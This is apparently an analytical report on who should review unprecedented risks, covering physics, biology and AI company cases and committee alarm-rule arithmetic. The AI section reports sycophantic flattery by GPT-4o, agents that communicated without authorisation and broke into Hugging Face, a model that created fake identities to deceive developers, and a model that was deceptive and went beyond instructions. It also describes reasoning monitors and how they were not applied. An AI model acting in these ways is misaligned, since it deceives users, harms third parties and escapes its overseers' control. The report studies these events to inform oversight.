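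Kent objected that the limits were not small when the possible harm was the death of everyone on Earth. Kent multiplied each probability limit by the world's population, which was about six billion at the time. The table applies the same calculation to four of the limits.

| Limit | Highest risk over ten years | Average deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
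| Brookhaven, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN physicists, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

The Brookhaven physicists had written that even the limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a risk with the same average death toll should not count as negligible. British rules for nuclear waste set a target of keeping the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying that standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth would mean keeping the yearly risk below about one in a million billion, a limit roughly two million times stricter than the CERN physicists' main one.

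These are upper limits rather than estimates, so the real risk could be zero, and Kent thought it was if current theory is correct. He accepted that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but pointed out that nobody had made that case. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists removed their reassuring remarks and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, but they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN review, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

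Kent thought physicists and administrators had set the standard for acceptable risk without help from risk specialists or the public. The physicists understood strangelets much better than an insurance analyst would, but an analyst would probably have done Kent's multiplication right away. Kent was a physicist too, though, so being outside the project may have mattered more than belonging to another profession.

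Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on acceptable limits well before anyone built it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also argued that ordinary scientific habits are not enough when the possible harm is so large, and that someone should be assigned to look for flaws in the safety case.

### The review at CERN

CERN faced a similar argument over its Large Hadron Collider. Some physicists had suggested that the machine might produce tiny black holes, which they expected to evaporate at once. In 2001 two of them proposed using the collider to test whether black holes do evaporate. Critics then asked why everybody was already assuming that they do. Wagner, who wrote the letter about Brookhaven, and one other person sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the machine from starting, but they failed.

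The five members of CERN's 2008 safety group were all physicists: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Urs Wiedemann and Igor Tkachev. All but Tkachev worked at CERN. The group relied heavily on a paper in which Mangano and the American physicist Steven Giddings concluded that black holes posed no significant risk. A panel of physicists from outside CERN endorsed the group's report. This made the review more independent of the laboratory but didn't add anyone trained in another field.

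According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is less likely than winning a one-in-a-billion lottery four times in a row. But a number that small is hard to trust, because the chance that the physicists made a mistake must be far larger.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

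P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and even if it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This makes the total risk about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

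The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The CERN physicists' argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a three in 1,000 chance of containing at least one.

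The experts had missed a gap in their argument. In 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. People can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held up.

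Knowing the theory well doesn't prevent such mistakes. In 1954 the Los Alamos laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of four to eight million tonnes of TNT. The designers had overlooked how one form of lithium would contribute, and the explosion reached 15 million tonnes. The fallout spread across part of the Marshall Islands and over a Japanese fishing boat, killing a member of its crew.

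Ord and colleagues thought the best guard against a flawed argument was to combine several independent ones, and praised Giddings and Mangano for doing so. Giddings and Mangano first argued that tiny black holes should evaporate. If some did not, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made in a collider to be dangerous while those made by particles from space were harmless. Current physics suggests they could not. Finally, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But arguments by the same two physicists could share a mistake, just as reviewers with the same training can share a blind spot.

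The formula's weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the experts are wrong, which nobody knows. A critic can make almost any experiment look reckless by choosing a high figure. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing false precision than for deciding whether to switch on a machine. Ord and colleagues used it to argue that CERN's report should not be final and that a further review needed people from outside theoretical physics, but CERN went ahead without such a review.

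### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread between people. Fouchier openly described the new virus as dangerous, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication.

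The board was more varied than the physicists' panels, with microbiologists, doctors and specialists in public health, security and law. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would help someone make the virus. Two months later, a World Health Organization meeting made up mainly of flu specialists favoured publishing the papers in full.

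The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to six to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority no longer thought the papers would help somebody cause harm in the near future, because the viruses did not seem to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the information could damage cooperation with other countries.

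The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help somebody make a dangerous virus. They also doubted its benefits because the virus might evolve differently in nature, and health officials had no system that could detect a new strain before it spread.

The reversal came partly from a correction of fact. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, told CIDRAP News in *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) that Fouchier's virus had killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses directly into their windpipes, not when the ferrets caught it through the air. Largely the same people reached both conclusions, about three months apart, so a change of membership can't explain the reversal.

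But even a varied committee can depend on a narrow set of witnesses, and the choice of who spoke to the board may have mattered. NIH said the board had considered advice from flu experts and unpublished data on the spread of the virus. Michael Osterholm, a public health specialist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen speakers who would lead it towards publication. The board was advising NIH, which had also paid for both studies, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* in CIDRAP News.

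The board also didn't see the papers until both viruses already existed, so its members could only discuss who should read about them. They recommended looking for such dangers early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for publication.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use the same form of each. Their proteins, for instance, are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Making a mirror bacterium was among their favourites. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that everybody had thought it was "cool".

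Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not attack it either. Glass said no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. The ethicists were there, but none of the biologists had described the danger, so the ethicists could hardly object to it.

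An immunologist at the 2019 meeting might not have spotted the problem straight away, and might even have reassured everybody. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard about mirror bacteria in 2024, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells have to detect the bacteria.

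The alarm came from elsewhere. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly mentioned the danger in the 1990s, but few people took it seriously. Someone on the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, later suggested looking into it. From 2019 Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2022 Esvelt took the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who had served on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers. Relman hoped other specialists would find a mistake in the reasoning, but none did.

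Relman and others then assembled a larger group and asked its members to try to disprove the danger. The group included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had held a grant to work towards mirror cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, and called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. The American Association of Immunologists identified the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov as a co-author (AAI, 2025).

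The warning was more persuasive because some of its authors were former enthusiasts arguing against their own research. Critics had doubts about some of its backers, and Zadeh connected the warning to Coefficient Giving's interest in risks to the distant future, which can make even a very unlikely disaster seem urgent. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who is trying to build a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, argued that a ban could hold back useful medicines. Andrew Ellington, who builds synthetic organisms in Texas, expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and struggle to find food. Zhu's obvious stake in the research doesn't make the objections wrong.

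By 2026 the warning had changed what institutions said and what some of them would fund. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror cell. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also called for clear limits. The scientists who wrote the warning knew of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties.

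Nobody knows yet whether the alarm about mirror life was justified. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that its creation could be ten to 30 years away. The most direct test would be to create the organism, which the people who raised the alarm want to prevent.

### Did insiders raise the alarm?

The cases only partly support the conclusion that insiders usually notice an unprecedented danger first and that everybody then argues about who should judge it.

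| Danger | Who judged it | Who raised it | Main complaint about the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Physicists building the bomb | Teller, one of those physicists | They privately decided what risk was acceptable |
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly molecular biologists, later with public members | Pollack, a cancer researcher | They made rules for their own research |
| Brookhaven collider | Four physicists | Wagner asked about black holes; Wilczek mentioned strangelets | They had a stake and no training in risk |
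| CERN collider | Five physicists | Critics outside CERN | Four worked for CERN |
| Bird flu papers | A mixed board of scientists, doctors and security and legal experts | No clear first | They heard from a one-sided set of speakers |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists, including former supporters | Chemists, then a funder's biosecurity staff | Some backers were unusually worried about remote risks |

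Insiders were clearly the first to raise the danger only with the atomic bomb and recombinant DNA, and even Pollack, who raised the concern about recombinant DNA, worked in a different laboratory from Berg. At Brookhaven, an outsider's question about one danger led an insider to mention a more plausible one. At CERN, physicists had described the black holes as an opportunity, and critics were the first to treat them as a threat. Enthusiasts for mirror bacteria were among the last to worry about them.

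The complaint that scientists were judging their own work mattered most in the disputes over recombinant DNA and the colliders. In 1942, secrecy prevented a fight over who should judge. The argument over mirror bacteria has mostly been about biology and which experiments to allow.

People who knew the science but were not committed to the project were often important. Pollack, Kent and Esvelt fit this description, but Teller does not. An AI company could look for such people among researchers who study models but did not build the one under review. That suggestion rests on a handful of cases, and the description would also fit many scientists who raised false alarms.

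### Why famous cases can mislead

These cases are famous because somebody raised an alarm and other people wrote about it. They don't include projects in which a committee quietly dismissed a good warning or nobody thought of the danger, or most of the silly warnings that experts correctly ignored.

The lack of disasters doesn't prove that the reviewers judged well either. The first bomb test, recombinant DNA research, both colliders and the publication of the bird flu papers all went ahead without the feared catastrophe. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of all five ending safely would still have been about 59%.

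Such a list can miss unknown hazards, as the history of refrigerators shows. Around 1930, manufacturers began to replace poisonous or flammable coolants with CFCs, chemicals that were neither and so seemed much safer. More than forty years later, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

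## What have AI companies' own reviewers caught and missed?

AI companies' reviewers have also had to judge dangers with little precedent, and five cases from 2025 and 2026 are public in enough detail to compare. In the first two, somebody saw a warning sign but the company carried on, and in the other three, the company held a model back. Four of the cases involve OpenAI, and much of the evidence comes from accounts the company wrote afterwards.

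| Case | Who saw the signal | How the company classed it | Test or monitor | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | A change of tone and style | No test for this behaviour | Unclear | OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days |
| Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026 | An internal team, then on-call staff | An outage and exposed credentials | Security alerts, but no monitoring of the models' reasoning | On-call staff, then leaders of the security response | Models broke into another company's systems |
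| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear | Hacking ability | Tests of hacking ability | Unclear | Only selected organisations got the model |
| Astra, August to September 2026 | Staff and experts who tested it | "Critical" hacking ability | Yes | Unclear | OpenAI delayed it, then released it with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staff who ran alignment tests | Deception and exceeding instructions | Yes | Unclear | OpenAI did not release it |

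### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it could be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed several checks. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In what staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version.

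Some of the designers said the model felt slightly off, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. The automated tests and users' reactions looked good. OpenAI decided that a few people's impressions were not enough to hold back the update, and released it. By Sunday 27 April it could see the mistake, and the next day it began to restore the old version.

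Whoever made the decision knew about the testers' unease, so this wasn't a hidden profile. They gave that unease less weight than the numbers, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought was the company's biggest mistake.

The A/B test results were also less independent of the training than they looked. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on that test.

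OpenAI did not say how often its testers call harmless updates slightly off, so outsiders can't judge how strong this warning was. If testers do this often, most of their warnings are false alarms, and the fact that this one proved right doesn't show that OpenAI should have listened to it.

A psychologist among the testers might have turned a vague feeling into a specific concern about vulnerable users. OpenAI admitted it had not paid much attention to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But the company already had people who understood the problem. The testers knew its rules for model behaviour, which discouraged sycophancy, and researchers were working on emotional reliance, though their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had no test for the problem and apparently no tester with the power to stop the launch. Its account does not mention a deadline, so it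 is unclear whether one played a part.

Before this episode, OpenAI had used its tests of deception mostly to track progress and seldom to block a release. Afterwards, it promised to treat deception, personality and other behavioural problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

More than a year later, several groups at OpenAI each saw part of a more serious problem. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and a research model that it never planned to release caused most of the trouble. Many copies of the models, called agents, worked on separate tasks. OpenAI did not intend them to communicate with one another or use the internet.

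An internal team saw an agent doing both in late May 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the alert to the agents' unauthorised communication, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. The leaders of this response did not know about the agents' communication or understand its importance.

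The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

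The security team's response in July looks like selective perception. Its members' job was to deal with outages and stolen credentials, and those were the problems they fixed. But they lacked the most important facts. An alignment researcher in charge might have asked why the agents were so active, or might also have rebuilt the service and moved on. The facts were scattered among different people, as in a hidden profile, but those people never seem to have discussed them together.

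Missing information is a weaker explanation for the June decision, because the responders knew the agents were communicating. They may have thought it was harmless or assumed that stopping a test was somebody else's decision. OpenAI has since worked on clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that people had been unsure about their authority, although the company did not explain the on-call staff's decision.

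OpenAI also had a better monitoring system, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, such as training its most advanced models and using them internally. Monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

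OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the missing monitoring mattered, but the calculation may overstate how much it would have helped. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to make the monitor better at detecting that kind of behaviour. People would also have had to respond to the alert, and in June they had let the test continue after an alert.

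Under OpenAI's new rule, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to show that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee in its summary of the incident. If neither body was told about the agents' behaviour, changing their members would have made no difference.

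### The employees who warned executives

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. This account comes from a *New York Times* report based on the messages, which The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

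The two employees seem to have identified the same gap that OpenAI later found. They lacked the authority to order more monitoring, and the people they warned, who had that authority, wanted to keep to a schedule. This is the clearest case here of a failure that better recognition of the problem would not have prevented.

Deadlines may not be the whole explanation. The research model involved in most of the incident had no release date, although the same staff may have been testing other models that did. The executives may also have received dozens of warnings about different problems, most of which led to nothing. How they handled those other warnings would show whether they were careless about safety in general or wrong only about this one.

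Giving the employees seats on a review committee might have helped, but only if the committee could require monitoring. Otherwise, they would still have had to make their argument to the same executives.

### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

Anthropic acted more cautiously with a dangerous model in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use the model's hacking ability to secure their own software.

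Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Penn may not have made the release decision herself. Under the rules Anthropic published in October 2024, Amodei and the responsible scaling officer would have made it, but the company may have changed the procedure since.

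If those two did make the decision, they limited their own company's product despite owning shares in the company. This would be some evidence that technically trained founders can act on a danger even when doing so is against their financial interest. The restriction may have cost them less than a cancellation would have, since some organisations still got the model. AI companies also already knew how to test for hacking, so the case is only weak evidence of whether these reviewers would have recognised a less familiar danger.

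### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It based this conclusion on tests from the previous few days and on experts' assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Unlike NASA's managers before the Challenger launch, OpenAI didn't wait for proof of danger and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

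Astra then got a perfect score on one established test, but staff worried that the model might have seen some of the material during training. So they built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could defeat a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that its safeguards were good enough for a release. At first, only a small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

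Membership could have mattered in these assessments. A lawyer who saw a score of 100% probably wouldn't ask whether the model had seen the questions before. However, the staff running the tests seem to have asked this, and they may not have sat on any committee. Neither announcement identifies who made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designated would have decided.

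The rules also helped the reviewers a lot. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before its models came near this level of hacking ability. The 2025 version requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if the company does not plan to release it. By 2026, the reviewers could compare Astra with a written definition that set out what had to happen next. The people who wrote the category when the danger was still hypothetical arguably did the harder part of noticing it.

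The Hugging Face incident had come to light less than three weeks earlier, so it is hard to identify a single cause. The incident may have made the same reviewers more cautious, and it may also have given them a clue they were slow to use. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts said in July that the incident showed OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident, one level lower, at High. Its August summary gave no rating for the research model that did most of the damage. However, the definition of Critical requires that a model can defeat many well-protected systems, which a break-in at one company does not prove.

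OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's reviewers reached a different conclusion about their own company's models. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models, safeguards and recent histories, so their decisions don't show whose reviewers judged risk better.

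Astra's release raised doubts about another part of OpenAI's review. OpenAI had simulated the test that led to the Hugging Face incident to see whether Astra would repeat it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of the simulations, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the institute's report of 28 September. In the institute's simulations, the released model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real life. Robert Kirk, who leads the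 institute's alignment testing, was still concerned because it also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI had designed its test around the previous accident, while the institute tested a different situation. A company that adds a test after every incident may become very good at preventing repeats of old accidents but still miss new kinds.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute published its report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray, Saachi Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that it had done worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the work it had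 permission to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

The danger had therefore been named and measured before anyone had to decide about this model. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. It is unclear whether the same evaluation stopped GPT-6.1.

Commercial pressure did not prevent the decision. OpenAI's annual developer event was a day away, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as an attempt to make the technology sound powerful, but thought OpenAI must have noticed that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns. Whatever the motive, OpenAI gave up a launch date, although it had reportedly told two employees earlier to put up with weak monitoring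 for the sake of its schedule.

Jain's seniority may have helped, but public statements don't show whether Jain, Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee made the decision. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release.

The timing doesn't much support an explanation based on membership either. Christiano joined the board's safety committee in the same month, and his concerns might have made the company more cautious. But according to the disputed *Financial Times* report that Constantin summarised, OpenAI had broken up its team for catastrophic risks in July. If both accounts are right, both changes came shortly before the company cancelled a model, but there is no evidence that either affected the decision.

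### Did the reviewers' backgrounds matter?

The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Both times, staff were uneasy about the model's behavior rather than about malicious users. The company overruled them in 2025, when they had only an impression, but cancelled the launch in 2026, when two test results were worse than the previous model's. Measurements seem to have been much more persuasive than impressions, as they were when NASA's managers asked the Challenger engineers for numbers.

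But in the 17 months between the two decisions, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release, its models became far more capable, and the Hugging Face incident publicly embarrassed it. Different people may also have made the second decision. No one can separate the effects of these changes without knowing who took part in each decision and what they argued.

The Hugging Face incident allows another rough comparison, because three groups at OpenAI dealt with related evidence. A team saw the unauthorised communication in May, on-call staff traced an alert to it in June, and security leaders handled the outage in July. None stopped the tests for good. If the groups had different professional backgrounds, this counts against the idea that a different profession would have been enough. But each group saw different facts, and OpenAI has not disclosed their backgrounds.

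Lack of authority was a more common problem in these cases than lack of knowledge. The company could ignore the doubts of the GPT-4o testers and of the employees who emailed executives about monitoring, and the staff who objected to Meta's chatbots were in a similar position. Only the *New York Times* report provides direct evidence of deadline pressure, though deadlines could have influenced the other decisions without anyone writing it down.

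All three dangers that reviewers caught were ones the companies could already test for. Committee membership therefore seems to have mattered less when reviewers made their decisions, since almost any competent committee can compare a score with a threshold. It may have mattered more when the companies chose their tests. OpenAI wrote a category for hacking in 2023, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy before April 2025. If different people had made those choices, the company might have caught the sycophancy and missed the hacking risk.

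None of these catches is an example of reviewers stopping a model over a danger that nobody had yet named or tested for. The two misses came closer to involving that kind of danger, and in both cases people at the company noticed something wrong.

### The cases nobody hears about

The public record is a poor sample of what reviewers do. Suppose reviewers at one company stop nine of ten dangerous releases without publicity, and the tenth makes the news. Reviewers at another company stop none of ten, but outsiders discover the harm from only one. In the public record, both groups appear to have failed once.

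Problems caught informally are especially hard to count, because an engineer may persuade a colleague to drop a risky feature before any committee sees it. Even formal decisions can stay secret for a long time. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested became public only because of a lawsuit.

Problems that reviewers miss usually become public when someone outside the company notices them. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, and Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Harm that spreads slowly, or that a victim never detects, may go unreported. Jackson also says that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

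The sample also provides more evidence about OpenAI than about its competitors. OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of both its misses, and reporters obtained internal emails. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not among the five cases, but their reviewers may have faced similar warnings and handled them better or worse.

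## Which membership rules could catch more unfamiliar risks, and at what cost?

Staff at OpenAI and Meta foresaw several problems but could not stop the products. A seat on a review committee would have helped them only if one or two worried members could make the committee act. An alarm rule sets how many members must be worried before the committee has to stop a product or investigate it. For an unfamiliar danger, that number can matter more than who the members are.

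### One worried member or four?

Suppose a committee has seven members who judge independently, without influencing one another or sharing blind spots. Each has a 20% chance of recognising an unfamiliar danger in a model and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

If one worried member is enough to raise an alarm, the committee misses the danger only when all seven members miss it. It therefore catches the danger 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79% of the time. It also raises a false alarm for 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% of safe models.

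If at least *k* members have to be worried, the chance of an alarm is:

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(7, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁷⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = 7

Here *p* is each member's chance of being worried, and C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of seven. When the danger is real, *p* is 0.2, and the sum for a majority of four is 35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ + 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷, or 3.3%.

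| Worried members needed | Chance of flagging a real danger | Chance of a false alarm about a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.02% |

The majority rule almost never raises a false alarm about a safe release, but it also lets through 29 of every 30 dangerous ones. It works much better for familiar dangers. If each member had a 70% chance of recognising a privacy breach, for example, at least four of the seven would recognise it 87% of the time, and false alarms would still be very rare. A company that has used majority votes successfully for years may therefore not realise how badly they work for a danger that most members can't recognise.

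Members' independence from one another matters just as much. If all seven members think exactly alike, the committee does no better than a single member under any of these rules, catching the danger 20% of the time and raising false alarms 5% of the time. Real committees fall somewhere between full independence and identical thinking. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), discussing the possible benefits of conflict in teams, cite work by Hollenbeck and colleagues on the value of members whose recommendations are uncorrelated.

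Discussion can make members less independent. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* describes research showing that some jurors vote with the majority although they privately prefer a different verdict. It also discusses the classic conformity experiments, in which people sometimes agreed with a majority that was wrong, but did so much less often when even one other person disagreed with the majority. This is another reason to collect members' concerns in writing before anyone speaks.

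Members may also hesitate to raise an alarm if one person's alarm can hold up a release. Suppose this halves each member's chance of flagging a real danger, to 10%, and reduces their chance of raising a false alarm to 1%. The one-member rule would then catch 52% of dangers, still far more than a majority vote does, and raise false alarms on about 7% of safe models.

### A specialist who can be outvoted

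Suppose the company replaces one member with a specialist who has an 80% chance of recognising the danger. The other six are generalists with a 5% chance each. If any one member can raise the alarm, the committee catches the danger 1 − 0.2 × 0.95⁶ = 85% of the time. If four must agree, at least three generalists have to recognise the danger along with the specialist, and the committee catches it only 0.2% of the time.

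With seven generalists and no specialist, the figures would have been 30% under the one-member rule and 0.02% under the majority rule. Adding the specialist helps a great deal under the first rule but hardly at all under the second. A company using the majority rule could truthfully announce that an alignment researcher had joined its committee, even if the appointment had almost no effect on which models it released.

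Giving everybody the same right isn't necessarily best either. If the generalists also raise false alarms 5% of the time, they are as likely to raise an alarm about a safe model as about a dangerous one, so their alarms contain no information about this danger. The table assumes the specialist has the same false alarm rate.

| Who can raise the alarm | Chance of flagging a real danger | Chance of a false alarm about a safe model |
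|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven | 85% | 30% |
| Only the specialist | 80% | 5% |
| Any four together | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Letting only the specialist raise the alarm looks like the best choice here, because it lowers the detection rate by only five percentage points while avoiding most of the false alarms. But the company has to know in advance which specialist it needs. If the danger turns out to be biological and the specialist studies deception by models, the detection rate may be 5% rather than 80%. The specialist may also be more prone to false alarms than the other members. If the specialist's false alarm rate were 20%, the figure in the second row would rise from 5% to 20%.

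The majority rule looks so bad partly because the calculation leaves out persuasion. If the specialist recognises the danger and has a 50% chance of convincing each generalist, the committee flags it about 53% of the time. If that chance is only 20%, the figure drops to 8%. A specialist without the right to raise an alarm therefore has to convince colleagues who can't check the claim. Both the Challenger engineers and the OpenAI employees who emailed executives were stuck in this position.

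### What should an alarm trigger?

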